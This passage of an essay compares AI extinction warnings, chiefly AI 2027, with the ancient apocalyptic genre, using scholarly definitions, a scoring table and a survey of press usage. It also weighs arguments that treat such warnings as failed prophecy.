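He has also reconsidered his exclusion of Daniel 2, where Daniel explains a king's dream. He left it out in 1979 because the interpreter is human. Writing in DiTommaso and Goff's collection, he says the chapter no longer looks exceptional, because the Dead Sea Scrolls include other texts that closely resemble the historical apocalypses but seem to have human interpreters. Scholars could widen the definition to include these texts, make them a subtype or treat them as a separate but related kind of text. He doesn't choose between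 these options, and says the important thing is to recognize both the similarities and the differences.

A wider definition that allows human interpreters would still exclude Coxon's thread, because the senior colleagues who fill that role have only their own experience and judgment. In Daniel 2, God sends the dream and Daniel says that God has revealed its meaning to him, so the knowledge still comes from another world even though a man delivers it.

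### A score for Daniel and *AI 2027*

Some scholars still define apocalyptic writing by a list of features. Greg Carey names eleven topics of "apocalyptic discourse", including heavenly visions, intense symbolism, cosmic catastrophe and determinism. DiTommaso acknowledges that a list like this is easy to apply to modern media as well as ancient texts. But he objects that "input determines output", meaning that the result only reflects what the scholar decided to put on the list.

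The table scores Daniel 7–12 and *AI 2027*, including both of its endings, on the thirteen headings that Collins's group used in 1979. The headings were never a scoring system, but using them as one shows what happens when a critic counts resemblances. In the strict column, *AI 2027* gets a point only for a literal match, while in the last column it also gets one for a substitution.

| Heading | Daniel 7–12 | *AI 2027*, strict | *AI 2027*, with substitutions |
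|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Medium of revelation | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Otherworldly mediator | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Human recipient | Yes | No | No |
| 4. Creation and first events | No | No | No |
| 5. Review of history | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6. Present salvation through knowledge | No | No | No |
| 7. Final crisis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Final judgment or destruction | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9. Final salvation | Yes | No | Yes |
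| 10. Otherworldly places or beings | Yes | No | Yes |
| 11. Exhortation by the mediator | No | No | No |
| 12. Instructions to the recipient | Yes | No | No |
| 13. Narrative conclusion | Yes | No | No |
| **Total** | **10** | **1** | **5** |

*AI 2027* gets only one strict point, for the final crisis. Collins requires just persecution or upheavals that disturb the order of nature or history, and an AI takeover would disturb history. He says the destruction and the salvation must come by supernatural means, so *AI 2027* gets those points only by substitution. The other two substitutions are a dated forecast for history disguised as prophecy and AIs for angels or demons.

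A score of five against ten suggests that *AI 2027* is half an apocalypse, which is misleading for several reasons.

All five of *AI 2027*'s points are for content. It scores on none of the six headings about form (the first three and the last three), which cover how the revelation happens and what the mediator and recipient do. Daniel scores on five of those six. A scholar who cared mainly about form would therefore see no resemblance.

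The total also combines two incompatible endings, taking the point for destruction from "race" and the point for salvation from "slowdown". Either ending alone would score four.

Five is also the lowest score a text could have and still meet the 1979 definition. Such a text would need only a medium of revelation, a mediator, a recipient, a final salvation and another world. *AI 2027* has the same score but matches only two of these headings, both by substitution, so it would not count as an apocalypse.

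A generous critic could raise *AI 2027*'s score further, to eight points, only two fewer than Daniel, by counting the scene in which superintelligences advise the president. The superintelligences would be the mediator, the president the recipient and their briefings the medium. In Daniel, these three headings describe how readers come to know everything else in the visions. The briefings don't do this for *AI 2027*, but both works would get the same three points.

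### Disagreements about AI and disagreements about a word

The definitions give these results for the five AI texts.

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 definition | All six elements | None qualifies |
| With the 1986 addition | The six elements and a purpose backed by divine authority | None qualifies, though the purpose partly matches |
| Rowland | Revelation of heavenly mysteries | None qualifies |
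| Reynolds | Revelatory form, with content about both time and another world | None qualifies |
| Usual idea of apocalyptic eschatology | Two ages, pessimism, supernatural rescue, an urgent hope | Partial match, mainly in urgency |
| DiTommaso's worldview | A final horizon within a larger order of good, evil and justice | *AI 2027* has the horizon only |
| St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology | Determinism, imminent crisis, triumph of good | Only the crisis clearly matches |
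| Prototype theory | Closeness to works such as Daniel and Revelation | All distant, *AI 2027* probably the closest |
| Family resemblance | Any overlapping similarities | All can qualify |

Much of the disagreement between these scholars is about what "apocalyptic" means, not about AI. Rowland and DiTommaso could agree about every event in *AI 2027* and still disagree about whether an apocalyptic text must include an end of history. Similarly, a journalist might call the scenario apocalyptic because nearly everyone dies, while a biblical scholar objects that it contains no revelation. They can settle this by saying which sense of the word they mean.

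Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definition. Critics who require an otherworldly being can still disagree about whether a superintelligence is enough like one to stand in for it. If the definition requires determinism, they can disagree about whether the companies in *AI 2027* are free to stop. They would have to settle that by looking at the story, including the committee's vote and its members' reasons for continuing.

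## How scholars, critics and journalists use "apocalyptic" about AI

The label "Apocalyptic AI" first described people who expected machines to save them. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, used it as the title of a 2008 article. He took his definition from early Jewish and Christian texts, whose writers felt alienated from the world and hoped God would replace it with a heavenly one, where the dead would live in purified bodies. Geraci found similar hopes in popular science books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who relied on evolution instead of God to bring about the new world.

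Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, restate the definition in more detail. Believers in Apocalyptic AI divide the universe into mind and body, and into software and hardware. They feel alienated because brains learn slowly and bodies die. They expect a glorious new world of computation, which Moravec calls the "Mind Fire", to solve both problems, and they expect people to join the AIs there by uploading their minds into machines. This story also echoes Revelation, where Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem appears. In the AI version, technology first creates a paradise on earth, and then machines replace biological life.

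Geraci's ancient sources include 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and Revelation, but also Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, so he is defining an outlook rather than a genre. Geraci and Robinson distinguish this outlook from two meanings of "apocalypse". "Properly speaking", they write, an apocalypse is a textual account of a divine revelation. In popular use, it is the end of the world, whether God, a nuclear war or an ecological disaster causes it.

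These three senses (worldview, genre and catastrophe) are enough to sort most of what people write about AI.

### From salvation to extinction

Geraci's definition fits Kurzweil well but AI extinction writing badly. Moravec wants to escape from a body that ages, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want people to go on living in their bodies. Their argument also rules out a strict division between software and the physical world. A glorious world of computation arrives in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, but humans are present only as stored brain scans. The writers also don't think evolution guarantees any of this, since they believe governments could still prevent it.

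When writers extend the label "apocalyptic" from people who expect to upload their minds to people who predict extinction, they also extend the suspicion of wishful thinking. Someone afraid of dying has an obvious motive for believing that he will soon be able to upload his mind, but someone who predicts that a machine will kill his family does not have that motive. He may have others, such as the excitement Wulfsohn admitted to, but a critic needs separate evidence for them.

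In her essay for the symposium, as Geraci and Robinson summarize it, Singler traces both the hope and the fear to anxiety, which is one of the better reasons for studying them together. She may well be right about many of the people involved. But people also go to the doctor because they are anxious, so finding anxiety behind a belief doesn't show that the belief is religious, or that it is false.

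Thelot gives less explanation for moving the label from optimists to pessimists. His essay for the Social Science Research Council opens with the robotic paradise of Moravec and Kurzweil, citing Geraci's 2008 article, and then applies the same pattern to "doomers". In his six stages for AI, the flawed human body, the promise of escape from it and the final digital utopia come from the optimists, while the danger of extinction comes from the pessimists. The divine rescuer becomes a researcher who works out how to give an AI the intended goals. Neither group believes the whole sequence. Thelot concludes that in the AI story, as in the Christian one, the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise", but Yudkowsky and Soares believe neither claim.

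Thelot also asks who the machine will save, and suspects it will be those who can afford the technology. That is a fair question for anyone who promises digital immortality, but it doesn't apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that the AI would kill everyone.

### A referee's reading of "apocalyptic"

Even a specialist can mistake which sense of "apocalyptic" a scholar means. Isbrücker's 2024 essay, which discusses Roko's Basilisk, cites DiTommaso and other scholars of apocalyptic belief and notes that the biblical Apocalypse ends well for the faithful. It appeared in a special issue of *Religions* on theology and science, and the journal published the referees' reports on the first draft.

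The first referee thought Isbrücker was asking whether discussion of AI has parallels in "the history of apocalyptic literatures", and answered that it clearly does. The second took "apocalyptic" in the title to mean "something very negative, destructive". This referee read the draft as a general essay about technology, not a study in theology, and suggested that Isbrücker consider adding a religious theme.

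The draft may have been partly to blame. Isbrücker's revision compared apocalypticism with transhumanist projects more directly. The published version still switches between senses of "apocalyptic" in places, as when it mentions Elon Musk's fear of a "terminator-style AI apocalypse".

The second referee also called AI "a very precious gift to humanity" and described this opinion as less "apocalyptic" than the author's. Here the word means little more than "pessimistic". By Geraci's definition, though, hope for what machines will do makes a writer more apocalyptic. If a referee for a journal of religion takes the word to imply catastrophe, most newspaper readers presumably do too.

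### The word in American newspapers

*How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, published in The Conversation in 2024, counts how often newspapers connect the word with AI. The Independent's *Dinner party conversation turns morbid* names the researchers as Erik Bleich and Christopher Star, two professors at Middlebury College in Vermont. One studies press coverage and the other studies the apocalypse in the ancient world.

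Bleich and Star collected every article containing "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" that *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post* published from 1980 to 2023. They removed articles centred on religion or entertainment. Of the rest, 9,380 mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI.

Nuclear war was the leading fear until the end of the Cold War. In the 1990s, disease and climate change overtook it, in roughly equal numbers, and climate change then led through the 2000s and 2010s. COVID-19 led to almost three times as many articles about disease in the first four years of the 2020s as in all of the 2010s. AI was practically absent until 2015. In 2023, for the first time, it appeared in more of these articles than nuclear war did.

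The count is limited evidence of what the word means. An article had to contain the word and mention AI, but it did not have to call AI apocalyptic, and one that mocked the idea counted as much as one that took it seriously. Bleich and Star say that secular uses of the word rarely include redemption, but they give no figures for this. Because they removed articles about religion, their data could not show how common the religious sense is, though it is clearly still in use. They cite a Pew survey from December 2022 in which 39% of Americans said they were living in the end times.

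The count does show that journalists apply "apocalyptic" to whatever people currently fear. They have used it for nuclear war, climate change and a coronavirus, which have little in common except the harm they do. Their use of the word for AI is therefore not evidence of anything specific about AI or the people who warn against it.

### Eleven recent uses

The eleven more recent articles below, from 2025 and 2026, all use "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in connection with AI. Their writers differ in which of the three senses they use.

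Most scholars, critics and journalists who use "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" about AI mean a disaster. When Douthat introduced Kokotajlo in May 2025 as "herald of the apocalypse", he meant an event that Kokotajlo predicts, though "herald" hints at the angels and seers who bring messages in the ancient books. Bryant (2026), in *The Perfect Apocalypse*, looks for a good title for a film about the threat from AI. On the religion website Patheos, religionprof (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* that the real threat is not Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, contrasts Silicon Valley's utopia with "a disaster we cannot comprehend". Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, complains that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. Wallens (2026), in *Red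 Lines*, argues that industry figures who warn of a "Rogue AI Apocalypse" are concealing reactionary aims.

Three of the writers, including Thelot and Kahn, use "apocalyptic" to mean a worldview. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn (2026) is surprised at how religious the writings of technology leaders are. He first considered Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 as economics, then decided that it was an eschatological vision, like the lion lying down with the lamb and the swords turned into ploughshares. Despite Kahn's title, this is close to Geraci's usage, because Musk is promising a better world. A biblical scholar might still quibble, since both images come from the prophet Isaiah. By Hanson's distinction, an economy without money in 2036 would be a prophet's hope, because it lies within history.

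The third is Peacock (2026), in *Religion news 25 September 2026*, a bulletin from the Religion Media Centre in Britain. One of its headlines says resistance to the acceleration of AI is "linked to religious ideas of the apocalypse".

The last two articles mix the senses of "apocalyptic." Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?*, a reprint of a 2025 Associated Press story, reports Hinton's warnings of an existential threat, which would be a catastrophe. It then describes executives and theorists who expect "a kind of technological apocalypse" that will begin a new age of human evolution, which is a form of salvation.

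The other is Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, by Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School. He uses the catastrophe sense when he calls films such as *The Matrix* apocalyptic. He then compares AI doomsaying with religious apocalypticism, and suggests that both can reassure believers, who feel they are on the side of a great power. He also appeals to the word's Greek meaning, and argues that predictions of the end often try to express something true but hidden about the present. Of the eleven, this comes closest to the genre sense, though he is describing the effect of such predictions and not the form of a text.

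Johnson also describes an *Atlantic* article by Adam Becker in which a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appears as a "prophet of doom". The word "apocalyptic" in this passage seems to be Johnson's own, so it isn't good evidence of how Becker uses it.

| Writer or outlet | Date | Words used | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douthat | May 2025 | "herald of the apocalypse" | Catastrophe |
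| Value the Markets | 2025 | "technological apocalypse" | Catastrophe and worldview |
| Thelot | February 2026 | "apocalyptic expectation" | Worldview |
| Religion News Service | Early 2026 | "religious apocalypticism and AI doomsaying" | Catastrophe, worldview and the Greek meaning |
| religionprof | September 2026 | "Agentic AI Apocalypse?" | Catastrophe |
| Bryant | September 2026 | "The Perfect Apocalypse" | Catastrophe |
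| Robbins | September 2026 | "The AI Apocalypse" | Catastrophe |
| Peacock | September 2026 | "religious ideas of the apocalypse" | Worldview |
| Mudd | October 2026 | "the AI apocalypse" | Catastrophe |
| Wallens | October 2026 | "Rogue AI Apocalypse" | Catastrophe |
| Kahn | November 2026 | "Apocalyptic Religion" | Worldview |

Six of the eleven use only the catastrophe sense, three use only the worldview sense, and two mix them. None claims that a text about AI belongs to the ancient genre. The sample is small and not random, and many of the phrases come from headlines, which editors often write. But specialists use the catastrophe sense too. Singler, for example, describes people concerned with existential risk as those who "speculate on AI apocalypses", meaning disasters.

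Two prominent critics make similar points using different words. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) calls the "race" ending of *AI 2027* a forecast of "an AI doomsday". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball writes that people treated Stephen Hawking's "prophecies" about AI with "guru-like gravitas".

Replacing the word with "disaster" shows whether it matters to an argument. Bryant's article would lose only a good title. Wallens's argument would also hold, because it concerns the motives of the people giving the warnings. Johnson reports a similar argument from Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which holds that talk of extinction attracts investment by making the technology look powerful. "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster", they write. This explanation works better for executives than for Coxon, who left before any of his equity vested.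 But whether it is right doesn't depend on whether the warnings are apocalyptic in any sense.

Kahn's and Thelot's arguments depend on a resemblance to religion, so they would fail if "disaster" replaced "apocalypse". The resemblance is fairly strong for the technologists Kahn describes, and much weaker for the extinction writers Thelot groups with them.

### The argument from failed prophecies

Thelot uses the resemblance between AI warnings and earlier apocalyptic predictions to argue that governments can worry less. He cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates predicted for apocalyptic events, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. He writes that the AI apocalypse is "no different than the ones of yesteryears", and that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties.

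1. Warnings of extinction by AI are apocalyptic.
2. Apocalyptic prophecies have always failed.
3. So these warnings will fail too.

The conclusion follows only if "apocalyptic" means the same thing in the first two steps. If it describes how the prophet formed the belief, by interpreting scripture or having a vision, then the 200 failures are good evidence. Anyone who calculates the date of the end from the 1,290 days in Daniel 12 is using a method that people have tried for centuries without success. But the first step is then false, because Kokotajlo extrapolates from trends in computing and Yudkowsky argues from how engineers train AI systems.

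If the word instead describes only the subject, the end of the world, the first step becomes true but the second becomes a poor guide, because people can predict the same event for very different reasons. If a hundred villagers wrongly predicted a volcanic eruption because of their dreams, that would be no reason to ignore a geologist who predicts one from seismograph readings.

Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, finds the same apocalyptic script in discussions of AI and of climate change. Both present a catastrophe as "inevitable yet avoidable" if people act now. Mascareño accepts that the script moves people to act, but worries that it oversimplifies causes and leads to ritual where people need explanations. A critic who rejects AI warnings solely because their subject and style fit this script would also have to reject climate warnings, which rest on decades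 of measurements.

Robbins gives an example from medieval England that supports the critics less than it first appears to. In 1014 Wulfstan, the Archbishop of York, told his listeners that the world was "nearing the end". The world didn't end, but he was right that England was in serious trouble. A Viking army had burned Oxford, and King Æthelred had fled to Normandy after a national campaign of prayer failed to stop the invaders.

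Counting failed predictions of human extinction is also a problem because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Suppose 200 predicted dates had each carried a 1% chance of extinction. The chance of surviving them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and the survivors would count 200 failures, just as they would if there had been no risk at all. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can treat their own survival as evidence that the risk was low.

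Failed religious prophecies still count fully against the people who made them. Nearly all apocalypses promise that some people will survive the end or rise again after it, so a correct prediction would have left many witnesses. If Christ had returned on one of the predicted dates, believers would have recorded it. Forecasts of total extinction have no comparable record against them, but the lack of one doesn't support them either.

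A prediction of disaster can also fail because people heeded it. Johnson points out that both religious and AI predictions tend to be conditional, so that some people will be spared if they are faithful, or if engineers give AI the right values. If governments banned superintelligence and nobody died, critics could add Yudkowsky and Soares to the list of failed prophets, but the list would not show whether they had been wrong or their warning had worked.

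A weaker version of the argument is still worth taking seriously. The long list shows that people easily convince themselves that they are living at the end of history, and AI experts can make the same mistake. AI researchers have promised too much before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that the early hopes for AI had mostly come to nothing. This history is a reason to distrust anyone who is certain and to check each step of the argument for extinction. It doesn't justify putting the probability of extinction near zero, particularly now that AI can do so much of what it once failed to do. Kokotajlo's forecasting record is more relevant than Wulfstan's, though it mostly concerns how fast AI improves, not whether it will kill people.

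### Singler and Croft

Steven Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, objected to dismissing the danger as myth when he debated with Singler at a Religion Media Centre event on 24 September 2026. Announcing the event in *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Future*, Bowring (2026) mentions warnings that AI could kill off humanity within the decade and asks what role religion can play in addressing the threat.

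According to The Korea Daily, Singler claimed that stories about AI depict a new world after the old one, and she asked why people keep describing the future of AI as either salvation or annihilation. She thought such language presents a tool as a transcendent being that decides humanity's fate, but she did not argue that AI is safe. In earlier research, she had argued that prophecies of doom have always been partly a criticism of how people behave in the present. A warning about AI can likewise be a moral judgment on the people who build and use it.

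Croft replied that no one should dismiss theories of AI extinction merely as modern apocalyptic myths, even if they contain religious language. He had worked on AI in the House of Lords, and he said that political leaders had failed for a decade to take warnings seriously. Frequent changes of government and prime minister had made it hard to keep Parliament's attention. AI had spread into warfare, health care and education faster than the public could discuss it, and even the companies had repeatedly revised their predicted dates for AGI.

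He is right that the language of a warning doesn't settle whether it is true. His evidence is less convincing on extinction, because the spread of AI through schools and hospitals shows that AI matters, not that it could kill everyone. He and Singler also may not have disagreed much. She was asking where the stories come from and what effect they have, and a story with ancient roots can still describe a real danger.

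The phrase "linked to religious ideas of the apocalypse" in Peacock's headline about the debate is ambiguous. It could mean that people who resist AI hold apocalyptic beliefs, or that people who want faster AI see resistance in religious terms. In the second reading, the supporters of rapid progress would be the apocalyptic ones. That reading is at least possible, because The Korea Daily reports that Singler discussed how investors such as Peter Thiel blend religion with AI.

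### AI writers on religious language

People who write about AI risk have noticed the comparison with religion and respond to it in different ways. When Douthat called Kokotajlo the herald of the apocalypse, he answered politely but warily, "Thanks for that introduction, I suppose". Kokotajlo soon added that he might be wrong, and interrupted the discussion of his scenario to say that the future is very hard to predict. His co-author, Scott Alexander, turned the comparison into a comic lecture.

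Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considers religious language harmful. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he asks people to avoid "doomerism". By this he means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He contrasts the many people who have thought soberly about these risks for years with those who became prominent when worry about AI was at its height, from 2023.

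Amodei agrees that AI is dangerous but objects to how these warnings are made. Bryant reports that in September 2026 Amodei published an essay warning that swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. His hopes have also been compared to religion. An Associated Press story on the increasingly religious language around technology, reprinted by Value the Markets, quotes his earlier essay "Machines of Loving Grace", where he predicts the defeat of most diseases and an escape from poverty for billions of people. That prediction is much closer to the salvation in Geraci's definition than anything in "AGI Ruin".

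The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized Amodei's passage on doomerism in his post *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He accused Amodei of "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly" or whose ideas might seem too weird. He thought Amodei was trying to look like the sensible middle between two extremes when the situation is not symmetrical at all.

Whether Mowshowitz is right depends on what "quasi-religious" means. Amodei's criticism is reasonable if the term describes people who hold a belief regardless of the evidence, though he would need to show that particular people do this. It is unfair if the term describes people whose conclusions merely sound like the Book of Revelation, because someone can reach an alarming conclusion by ordinary reasoning. Amodei's own warning about rogue agents, for example, would sound apocalyptic to many newspaper readers.
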